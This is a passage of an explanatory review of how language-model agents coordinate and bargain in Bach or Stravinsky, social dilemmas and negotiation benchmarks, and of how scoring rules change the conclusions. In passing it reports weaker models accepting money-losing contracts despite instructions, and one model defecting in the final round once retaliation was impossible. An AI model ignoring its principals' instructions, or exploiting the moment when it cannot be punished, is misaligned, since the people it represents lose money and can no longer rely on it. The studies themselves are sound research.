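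In Bach or Stravinsky, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 failed to alternate with it and tended to choose its own preferred option, which lowered its score. A player who always chooses its preferred option against this program gets 50 points, compared with 85 for alternating in step with it.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 only to predict the program's next choice, it learned to predict the alternation correctly, but it didn't adapt its own choices to the pattern. When the prompt asked it to predict the program's choice before making its own, GPT-4 began alternating from the sixth round. This method, which Akata and colleagues call social chain-of-thought prompting, also improved coordination when GPT-4 played with people.

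The test is fairly easy in one respect, because the partner alternates from the start and the model only has to join in. The result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have started taking turns with a partner that was also holding out for its preferred option.

### Ten rounds between copies

Later models differ much more from each other. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, tested four models in February 2025. Two agents running on the same model played ten rounds without communicating. The prompts came in five languages and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. The Prisoner's Dilemma had three versions with different payoffs. On average, the models behaved as follows:

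| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Bach or Stravinsky by the last rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | Cooperated more over time | Matched almost every time |
| **GPT-4o** | Defected more over time in two of three versions | Matched moderately often |
| **Mistral Large** | Steady in two versions, more cooperative over time in the third | Missed moderately often |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | Cooperated more over time | Mostly failed to match |

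Llama 3.1 405B's results differed most clearly between the two games. Its agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but mostly failed to coordinate over ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4o showed roughly the opposite pattern. Four models are too few to establish a general relation, but Llama's results show that growing cooperation in one game doesn't guarantee coordination in the other.

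The averages include games in which the agents had been told to be selfish, and payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky fell sharply in those games. Claude's agents had the same instructions and still eventually coordinated, so the word "selfish" can't fully explain Llama's failure. Since a selfish player gains nothing by failing to coordinate, the models seem to have taken "selfish" to mean "stubborn".

Buscemi and colleagues measured how often the two agents chose the same option and how many points they earned. Claude's near-perfect matching could therefore mean that its agents took turns or that one gave way in every round, a difference that would matter to two firms using such agents.

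### Do messages help?

Communication should make Bach or Stravinsky easier. In the human experiments that Isoni and colleagues reviewed, one non-binding message from one player was nearly enough to settle which outcome the pair coordinated on. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested whether this holds for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The models played one or ten rounds in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, and in half of the games they exchanged a message before each choice.

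According to the paper, communication fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but reduces alignment in Bach or Stravinsky. The detailed results for the Prisoner's Dilemma are more mixed. Messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese, and they made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

The results for Bach or Stravinsky fit the conclusion better. Without messages, GPT-4o's agents almost always chose different options at first, but improved to moderate alignment over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and ended up less aligned. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them, although its total rewards in Vietnamese were at least as high with messages. The margins of error are wide because Bach or Stravinsky had only a third as many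 runs as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

One possible explanation is that both agents could send messages. If each announces its own favorite, they know more about each other but still have to decide who gives way. The 7,920 messages from these games could show whether agents did this and whether any suggested taking turns, but Buscemi and colleagues analyzed only the messages' length and most frequent words. In English, the common words included "preference" and "appreciate", which suggests polite conversation but doesn't show what the agents proposed.

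### Copies that meet only once

The newest models with published results in both games appear to be Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in August 2026, along with eleven smaller open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played a single round without communicating. The prompt told each copy that the other player was running the same model, and asked it to maximize its own reward. The researchers varied the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't be mistaken for coordination.

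They scored each pair's combined payoff. A score of 0 means that the pair did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 means the best possible total, and −1 the worst. Their example of Bach or Stravinsky uses the payoffs (3,2) and (2,3), for which the symmetric equilibrium gives each player 1.2, or 2.4 together. If the copies meet in a share *m* of games, their expected total is 5*m*, so:

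score = (5*m* − 2.4) ÷ 2.6 if the total is at least 2.4

score = (5*m* − 2.4) ÷ 2.4 if it is less

Two players who each toss their own coin meet half the time and score 0.04.

Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible total in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and Bach or Stravinsky. With the payoffs above, a score in that range would mean its copies chose the same concert in 72% to 79% of the Bach or Stravinsky games, which is much better than chance.

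Among the small models, Gemma 4 e4B was middling in most types of game but scored −0.88 in Bach or Stravinsky. In the (3,2) example, that score would mean the two players met only about 6% of the time.

Sinishaw and colleagues point out that knowing the partner is a copy helps in some games and hurts in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can reason that a copy will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, if both copies reason the same way and choose their own favorite, they end up at different concerts.

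A pair can still succeed by using a shared rule, such as always going to Player 1's favorite. Two copies of a model are likely to think of the same rule, but agents from different companies might not, just as models in the cat-or-dog game used different codes for the light. In a single round, the players can't take turns, so one member of a successful pair always gets the smaller payoff. High scores here are therefore evidence that copies can coordinate with each other, but not that a model can reach agreement with an unfamiliar agent.

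None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, whose programs coordinated well with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked V2. The failures of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and the small Gemma models therefore don't establish the limits of current systems.

### Does a score in one game predict the score in the other?

Correlating scores in social dilemmas with scores in bargaining problems across many models would directly test whether a dilemma score is a valid measure of cooperation more broadly. None of the studies above reports this correlation, but one benchmark publishes enough data for a rough estimate.

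Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, tested fifteen models that can interpret images in ten video-style games. Coin Dilemma is a version of the Coin Game, and Battle of the Colors is modelled on Bach or Stravinsky. The researchers measured how often each model correctly predicted another player's next move. They separately scored the points it earned when it played, with 0 for random play and 100 for the best possible play. Here are the results for six of the models:

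| Model | Coin Dilemma: correct predictions | Coin Dilemma: playing score | Battle of the Colors: correct predictions | Battle of the Colors: playing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 52.5% | −9.6 | 60.0% | 33.8 |
| **o3** | 59.2% | −0.4 | 61.5% | 16.7 |
| **UI-TARS-1.5** | 63.0% | 33.1 | 50.0% | 13.6 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 53.8% | 4.6 | 43.2% | 2.5 |
| **InternVL3-78B** | 37.0% | 5.0 | 30.2% | 1.5 |
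| **GPT-4.1** | 49.8% | 17.8 | 38.0% | 0.5 |

Across all fifteen models, the correlation between the two playing scores is −0.08, but this figure is too fragile to show that the games measure different abilities. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro changes it to 0.44, and leaving out only UI-TARS-1.5 changes it to −0.52. Most of the models played about as well as random players, so there is little difference in skill to correlate. Twelve scored 4 or less in Battle of the Colors, and thirteen scored 5 or less in Coin Dilemma.

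In Battle of the Colors, the three models that best predicted the other player's moves also earned the three highest playing scores. In Coin Dilemma, o3 was second best at predicting but scored slightly below random play. Xu and colleagues describe o3 as better at collecting coins than InternVL3-78B but more self-interested. Doing well in Battle of the Colors may mostly require understanding the other player, while Coin Dilemma also depends on how the model chooses to treat that player. Telling o3 to be cooperative or self-interested changed its results considerably in these games.

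*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has a larger sample, with 25 models and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. Because coordination scores vary so little, knowing a model's cooperation rate doesn't help much in predicting its coordination score.

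The coordination score combines two versions of Bach or Stravinsky with two Stag Hunts, a game of guessing the most obvious option, and Matching Pennies, so it doesn't isolate play in Bach or Stravinsky either. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a high matching rate doesn't show skill. The nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also played Bach or Stravinsky only against fixed programs, once per program. Each program either always chose the same option or alternated between the two.

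The study found habits in the dilemmas that probably have no equivalent in Bach or Stravinsky. In the tenth and last round of the cooperation games, when nobody could retaliate any more, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 54% in the ninth round to 0%. A benchmark of social dilemmas should record this difference, but it wouldn't matter in Bach or Stravinsky, where a player gains nothing by abandoning its partner in the last round.

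In one game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. The study reports that average demands ranged from 32% to 51% regardless of a model's cooperation rate, and concludes that cooperativeness and toughness in bargaining are separate traits. The evidence for this is limited, because the range comes from games between models, played by only sixteen mostly cheaper models, none of which cooperated more than 57% of the time. The study also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% while OpenAI's newest models cooperated less and demanded more, which suggests that the two traits are related.

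The full data are public, with separate records for each game, so anyone could compare how the sixteen models that played each other did in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Bach or Stravinsky without running another experiment. The records also include how often each model chose its own favorite.

### Why do the models miss each other?

A model may fail in Bach or Stravinsky because it doesn't find the strategy of taking turns, because it keeps choosing its own preferred option, or because it and its partner apply different standards of fairness. The remedy would depend on the cause, since a hint might be enough for a model that hasn't found the strategy, but one that keeps choosing its preferred option needs a reason to give way.

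Two players with no plan should meet about half the time. GPT-4o's agents missed each other almost every time at first, and Gemma 4 e4B's copies apparently did too. Not knowing how to take turns wouldn't by itself produce such a regular pattern. Each agent must have been choosing according to its role, either going to its own favorite or deferring to the other's. It is more likely that each went to its own favorite, since agents told to be selfish did worse than agents told to be cooperative.

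*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* provides more evidence that models insist on their own preferences. It compares four open models when they answer immediately and when they reason first. When they answered immediately, they coordinated in almost every case in games like Bach or Stravinsky, so they can evidently find a shared option. When they reasoned first, the second player began to assert its own preference and coordination declined.

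Reasoning also undermined cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Llama-70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting. Its perfect cooperation had depended on the game's presentation rather than its payoffs, which is a reason to be wary of perfect scores.

What a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons, which could explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4 coordinated better when it thought before choosing. GPT-4 was told specifically to predict the other player. General reasoning about a game can just as easily lead a model to notice that it prefers the other concert.

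GPT-4 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. It recognized the program's turn-taking pattern, and it wasn't very determined to get its favorite, since it gave that up as soon as the prompt asked for a prediction. Without that prompt, it didn't use the pattern to choose its moves. A benchmark that recorded only points would have missed this, because stubbornness would produce the same result.

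These experiments can't test whether agents clash because they have different ideas of fairness, which is the explanation that matters most for the clash that Stastny and colleagues produced. With symmetric payoffs such as (10,7) and (7,10), taking turns satisfies every impartial rule. Two agents might still disagree about who goes first, but neither could defend its answer as fairer.

Asymmetric payoffs would allow a fairly simple test. Suppose Bach gives A 4 points and B 1, Stravinsky gives each player 2, and a model plays first as A and then as B. A model that insists on its own favorite will choose Bach as A and Stravinsky as B. A model that wants the largest total will choose Bach in both roles, even though it gets one point less as B, and a model that wants to help the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky in both. Researchers could then pair models that follow different rules and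 see whether they agree within ten rounds.

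## Do negotiation benchmarks test what social dilemmas leave out?

Choosing a concert without talking is a crude kind of bargaining. In a real negotiation, agents make offers and concessions, hide what they want and sometimes walk away. Several benchmarks published in 2026 include all of this when they test language models on negotiations over prices, jobs and supply contracts. These tests are much closer to the two firms' problem than the Prisoner's Dilemma is. But many of them reward a model for getting a larger share, which is a different skill from reaching agreement.

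### A price with hidden limits

Suppose the workshop and the bicycle company have agreed on everything except the price of a frame. The workshop could sell to another customer for $60, and the company could buy from another supplier for $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than these outside options, and the price only determines how they divide the $40 gain. Negotiation researchers call this range the zone of possible agreement.

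An outside option affects the terms even when nobody takes it, as it did for the friends choosing a concert. If the other customer raises its offer to $80, the midpoint of the range rises from $80 to $90.

Hidden limits can prevent a good deal. Suppose the workshop can make only one offer, and thinks the company's limit is equally likely to be $70 or $100. If it asks for $69, the company always accepts and the workshop gains $9. If it asks for $99, the company accepts half the time, and the workshop gains $39 × 1/2 = $19.50 on average. A workshop that wants the most money will therefore ask for $99, and half the time it will lose a sale that could have benefited both firms. A company whose limit is $70 would like to say so, but it would have a reason to say this even if its limit were $100.

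If the company knew the workshop's limit, letting it make the offer would solve this problem, since it could offer $61 and always get a deal. There is no general solution when both limits are hidden.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) uses a trading game in which no solution is both Pareto-efficient and incentive-compatible (nobody gains by misrepresenting what they want). Some missed deals therefore result from hidden information rather than uncooperative agents.

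Agents can also miss a deal when nothing is hidden. Suppose both firms know the limits, and each decides in advance whether its agent will be firm or flexible. A firm agent commits itself to a price that gives its owner $30 of the $40, and two flexible agents split the gain equally. The workshop's gain comes first in each cell:

| | Company firm | Company flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Workshop firm** | 0, 0 | 30, 10 |
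| **Workshop flexible** | 10, 30 | 20, 20 |

Each side wants to be firm only if the other is flexible, as with the agents that could insist on one welfare function. A benchmark that counts deals or adds up the gains gives three of the four cells the same score, while one that scores the workshop's share ranks (30,10) highest.

### Total gain and one side's share

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures both the total gain and how the agents divide it. Zhu and colleagues adapted the scenarios from a business-school negotiation course. Two agents, each with private information and an outside option, have six rounds to agree. To enter the main test, a model first had to walk away from a property sale in which no deal could satisfy both sides. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, and 13 entered the main test.

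They paired each model with a copy of itself to measure the total gain in a job negotiation with six issues, such as salary, start date and location. The two sides care about these issues to different degrees, so they can both gain by trading concessions. The researchers then paired different models and ranked them by the difference between the two sides' shares. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Total gain with a copy (% of maximum) | Rank by share, several issues | Rank by share, price only |
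|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 96% | 3 | 1 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 95% | 2 | 7 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 84% | 4 | 2 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 80% | 1 | 11 |
| **o4-mini-high** | 78% | 13 | 8 |

Pairs of business students averaged 87% of the maximum. Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students at creating value with a copy of itself, yet it ranked first at claiming value from other models in negotiations over several issues. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but a model's share is evidently a poor predictor of how much it adds to the total.

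Neither score gives much weight to the risk of no deal. The averages for total gain leave out failed negotiations, so they can rise even when fewer negotiations succeed. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash extra software for tracking its partner's wishes and planning each round, its average rose from 75% to 86%, but its verified agreements fell from 20 out of 20 to 12. If the eight failures had counted as zero, the average would have fallen to 52%. In the ranking by share, a failure that leaves both sides with nothing is at worst a tie.

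GPT-5 also negotiated with students. In a property sale, it took 60.3% of the gain, but the students always played the seller, which may explain part of the difference. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, which wasn't significantly more than GPT-5's share.

TERMS-Bench puts more weight on the risk of no deal but rewards only one side's gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had each of 13 models negotiate a price 1,800 times with a program. The program has a hidden limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden stance, such as conciliatory or aggressive. A language model puts its decisions into words but doesn't affect them. In a third of the negotiations, no price suits both sides. In the rest, the main score is the share of the available gain that the tested model captures, with 0 for no deal:

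| Agent | Deals when a deal was possible | Average share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| **Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro** | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| **Simple program** | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 52.2% | 18.9% |

The simple program moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It closed as many deals as the best models, so a high deal rate isn't much of an achievement here. When no price suited both sides, twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to a deal, and the other did once in 600 negotiations.

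An agent that always agreed on the midpoint would score 50%, lower than every model except GPT-4o-mini. A firm choosing an agent to represent it might reasonably want the one that scores 69%. But two copies of that agent can't both score 69% when negotiating with each other, and the test doesn't show what would happen if they tried.

A model can also lose points by being accommodating. Every model in TERMS-Bench captured less when the program's messages gave real hints about its stance than when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in a car sale with ten terms. When they gave only the seller a ranked list of the buyer's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had a list. The seller's private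 reasoning showed that it understood the preferences, but it often satisfied them without asking for enough in return. When both sides had lists, though, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148.

More capable agents seem to create more value together and to take a larger share of it from weaker partners. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports this pattern in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or allocated a public budget. A firm with a weak agent could therefore end up worse off when its partner upgrades to a stronger one, even if the total value grows.

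### Private information and partners from different companies

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report deals, total gain and its division separately, with no combined score. In their supply-chain negotiation, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and retails for $60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40.

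A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who knows can ask for much more. The two sides' expected combined gain is largest when the order equals average demand, at about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A buyer that pretends demand is low may have to order too few units to be convincing, and both sides then lose some of the possible gain.

Liang and Xu compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly as offers arrive. Delay reduces an agent's payoff, which is multiplied by the agent's patience number once for every round after the first. A $100 gain in the third round is worth $81 to an agent with a patience of 0.9 and $16 to one with a patience of 0.4.

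The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These are the main results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself:

| Measure | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiations ending in a deal** | 98.9% | 100% |
| **Average rounds** | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| **Share of the best total gain, ignoring delay** | 95.4% | 100% |
| **Share of the best total gain, after the cost of delay** | 66.2% | 96.4% |

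The last row depends heavily on the patience numbers, which the researchers chose. A round between language models takes seconds, so real firms might lose almost nothing by waiting. Liang and Xu call this measure a stress test.

The deal rate also overstates success because it counts contracts that lose money for one side. On average, the weakest model from each company accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions not to. The three strongest models never did so when negotiating with copies of themselves.

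Liang and Xu also paired the strongest models from the three companies with each other. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal, and every pairing captured over 95% of the best possible total gain, not counting the cost of delay. The division of the gain varied. Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller.

This is good evidence that agents from different companies can reach agreement even when they want different terms. But the conditions favored agreement. The same researchers wrote all the prompts, which gave both agents the payoff formulas and both patience numbers. Neither side had an outside option, so any profitable contract was better than none. The payment could be any amount, so the agents could bring their offers closer in small steps.

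The models may also have treated similar splits as reasonable. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer's benchmark share was about 13% of the gain, but buyers dealing with copies of themselves got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, its benchmark share was 91%, but it got 71%. All nine models divided the gain more equally than the benchmark. A shared tendency towards even splits could make agreement easier, though the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

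### Who prevented the deal?

A failed vote can make the wrong agent look uncooperative. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model represent three groups, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative requests a plan, another decides which plan to put to a vote, and all three must approve it. Otherwise, everyone gets the fallback. All the payoffs are known to the proposer. In one game, they were:

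| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested plan** | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| **Plan put to the vote** | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| **Another compromise** | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| **Fallback** | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The requesting party voted no because the plan on the ballot would have lowered its score by 9 points. It had already asked for a plan that was better for everyone than the fallback, though from the votes alone it would seem to have blocked the deal. The proposer had no realistic chance of getting 77 points and could have had 57 by offering the other compromise.

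This was typical. In 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the requesting party always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only 6. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing a plan at random would have done about as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. The voters approved every plan that helped all three groups, and the requesting party vetoed every plan that would have hurt it.

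The proposer mostly offered the plan with the highest payoff for its own group, even though that plan couldn't pass. Neither hidden information nor a dispute about fairness can explain these failures. Ali's main measure rewards a deal that makes everyone better off, regardless of the total payoff or who gains most. A score based on total payoff would have favored the plan that the requesting party vetoed, since it has the largest total.

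Counting deals would also be misleading. In an earlier set of 12 games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off. Only two offers passed when unanimity was required, but both benefited everyone.

### Do the rankings hold in other negotiations?

In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced a benchmark based on scoreable games, a format for teaching negotiation. Six parties discuss five issues over 24 rounds, and each has private scores for the options and a minimum score it will accept. A final proposal succeeds if at least five parties can accept it, including two that have a veto. The benchmark therefore rewards an acceptable deal rather than a high combined score or a large share for one party.

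Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reproduced the benchmark with more models. The table shows how often each model reached an acceptable deal. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

| Agent | Base game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 81% | 65% | 70% | 86% |
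| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 85% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| **Mistral Small** | 80% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 55% | 35% | 15% | 55% |
| **Simple program** | 63% | 79% | 68% | 83% |

Mistral Small beat GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the base game but lost to it by 55 points in Game 3. The new results come from only 20 runs per game, so small differences may be noise, but a drop from 80% to 0% is too large to be noise. The simple program, which adjusts one issue at a time until the current party's minimum is met, beat all three newly tested models in Games 2 and 3.

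The number of acceptable deals doesn't explain the changes in ranking, because it is almost the same in every game (55 or 57 out of 720). Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also compared how many options were worth nothing to a party and how much the parties' preferences overlapped, but found only modest differences. They conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of models' negotiating skill.

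That is a serious problem for construct validity, because if nobody knows why a model succeeds in one game and fails in another, nobody can say which game a real negotiation resembles. The models in this study are old, and two newer ones had success rates of 90% and 95% in the base game. But Claude Opus 4.5's fall from first to eleventh place in PieArena suggests that the problem isn't limited to weak models.

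Model rankings can be stable when the task changes less. Zhang and colleagues repeated their price negotiations with real products and price histories from Amazon, and the rank correlation with the original test was 0.90 across eleven models. This supports using the scores for other price negotiations, but provides little evidence about negotiations with several issues or parties.

### Choosing a negotiator is also a game

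A model's rank also depends on its partners, as it did in the Concordia Contest. In the table of firm and flexible agents, a firm agent would rank first if all the others were flexible, but if every company then adopted it, nobody would make a deal.

In work presented at a 2025 workshop, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, deal with this by treating the choice of model as a game in itself, which they call a meta-game. The method works roughly like this:

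1. Pair the available negotiators with each other and estimate the average payoffs.
2. Treat each negotiator as one possible choice in a larger game.
3. Find the equilibria of that game.
4. Judge the negotiators by how they perform against the mix of partners found in equilibrium.

In one equilibrium of the two-firm example, each side chooses a firm agent half the time. A firm agent then averages 30 × 1/2 = $15, and a flexible one also averages (20 + 10)/2 = $15. A quarter of negotiations fail, and both sides do worse than the $20 they would each get if both were flexible. The analysis also calculates the regret of each choice, which is how much a side could gain by switching. If both sides choose flexible agents, each has a regret of $10, because a firm agent would earn $30 instead of $20.

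Smithline and colleagues applied the method to nine language-model variants and several simpler agents, all of which had to divide items they valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o balanced total welfare and fairness best and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

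The researchers measured fairness partly by envy-freeness, which means neither side would rather have the other's items. This avoids comparing one side's points with the other's, since each side judges both bundles by its own values. Envy-freeness doesn't always settle the division, because several divisions may be envy-free and each side may prefer a different one.

### What is still missing

The table summarizes how far these tests fill the gap left by social dilemmas.

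| Test | What it rewards | Asymmetric bargaining problem | Competing principles of fairness | Independently built partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PieArena, copies** | Total gain | Yes | No | No |
| **PieArena, different models** | One side's share | Yes, except in the price negotiation | Not by design | Yes |
| **TERMS-Bench** | One side's share, with 0 for no deal | No | No | A fixed program |
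| **Supply-chain study** | Deals, total and share, reported separately | Yes, in patience and information | Not by design | Yes, in some pairings |
| **Veto study** | A deal that benefits everyone | Yes | No | No |
| **Scoreable games** | A deal that enough parties can accept | Yes | No | No |
| **Meta-game analysis** | Own payoff, total welfare and fairness | Depends on the items | Not by design | Yes |

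None of these tests deliberately gives the agents different principles of fairness. In a simple price negotiation, doing so might make little difference. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. Every price in that range produces the same total gain, so the utilitarian rule doesn't favor any of them. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all select the midpoint, $80. Agents may still fail to find the midpoint if the limits are hidden, or refuse it because they want more, but they have little reason to disagree about whether it is fair.

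Payments can also remove a conflict between principles. Suppose the workshop and the company can choose between two delivery plans. One gives them gains of $40 and $10, and the other gives them $20 each. Without payments, they have to choose between the larger total and the equal split, as in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. But if they can adjust the price, they can choose the first plan and move $15 from the workshop to the company, which leaves each with $25, more than either would get under the equal plan.

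Most of the tests that pair models from different companies include a price, a salary or some other payment. The veto study and the scoreable games use fixed plans without freely set payments, but the same model plays every role. Ali's proposer could have faced a clash over two acceptable compromises, which is closer to the clash that defeated Stastny and colleagues' agents, but all three representatives had the same instructions and training.

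The workshop and the bicycle company can trade a longer wait for payment against a higher price. Agents have a harder problem when they must choose between fixed plans and have no way to compensate the side that gives way. Success in a price negotiation is weak evidence that they could solve it.

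## How do scoring and test conditions change the conclusion?

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is about the simplest game in which players choose between fixed plans and can't compensate whoever gives way. If both players choose Bach, A gets 4 points and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets any. Even in this game, whether agents look cooperative depends on how they are scored, who their partners are and what they know.

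### Five scores for the same four pairs

Suppose four pairs of agents play many rounds. The first pair always goes to Bach, the second always goes to Stravinsky, and the third alternates. The fourth meets at Bach half the time and fails to meet otherwise.

| Pair | Average payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product | Rate of agreement | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Bach** | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
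| **Always Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 2 |
| **Alternating** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 100% | 3 |
| **Bach or nothing** | 2, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 2 |

The Bach pair scores highest on the sum of the two players' payoffs, the Stravinsky pair on the minimum, and the alternating pair on the product. All three pairs have the same rate of agreement.

A's payoff is the most misleading of the five measures of cooperation. It is 2 both for the Stravinsky pair, which never fails, and for the last pair, which fails half the time. B's payoff drops from 2 with the Stravinsky pair to 0.5 with the last pair.

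The sum has a similar weakness. A total of 4 can come from always meeting at Stravinsky, or from meeting at Bach 80% of the time and missing each other otherwise. The product depends on whether researchers multiply the payoffs before or after averaging across rounds. If they multiply first, both concerts give 4 every time, and the alternating pair no longer has the higher score.

Stastny and colleagues' normalized score keeps each pair's best result from a list of welfare functions. With only the utilitarian and egalitarian functions on the list, the four pairs get 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The alternating pair gets 0.9 because it reaches 4.5/5 (0.9) of the best possible sum and 1.5/2 (0.75) of the best possible minimum. If researchers add the Nash function, this pair gets 1 because no other arrangement has a higher product.

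Adding a rule to the list can raise scores but never lower them. Suppose researchers add a rule that counts A's points at half their value. Both concerts are then worth 3 in total, so every pair that always meets scores 1, and the score becomes the same as the rate of agreement. Adding this rule is reasonable for researchers who don't want to judge how agents divide the gains, but readers need to know which rules are on the list to interpret the score.

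### Changing only the partners

Now suppose that half of a large population follows the sum rule and half follows the minimum rule, and that agents can neither communicate nor adapt. Sum agents always go to Bach and minimum agents always go to Stravinsky, so two agents meet only if they follow the same rule. Every agent always meets copies of itself, but random pairs meet only 50% of the time. If 90% of the agents followed the sum rule, random pairs would meet 82% of the time.

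In a small test, the agreement rate also depends on whether researchers count self-play. With two agents of each kind, two of the six pairs agree (33%). Including each agent's games with itself raises the rate to six of ten (60%).

The mix of agents also determines which ones earn more. If agents play both roles equally often, a sum agent averages 2.5 with its own kind and a minimum agent averages 2. In an evenly split population, sum agents average 1.25 and minimum agents average 1. If only 40% of the population follows the sum rule, sum agents average 1 and minimum agents average 1.2, so the ranking reverses even though no agent has changed its behavior.

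Current language models can be just as sensitive to their partners, at least in a social dilemma. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had groups of six play a game in which each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, all players lose their remaining units with a known probability. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but groups with five copies of it and one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini copies contributed exactly their share, which left no margin when Qwen stopped contributing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 did better with the same partner because they contributed more than they needed to.

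### Averages, Elo ratings and evolution

Researchers often reduce such results to a ranking. Suppose they test the two kinds of agent above and a stubborn agent that always goes to its own favorite, which is Bach as A and Stravinsky as B. The table shows what each earns on average across both roles:

| Agent | With a sum agent | With a minimum agent | With a stubborn agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
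| **Sum** | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Minimum** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Stubborn** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

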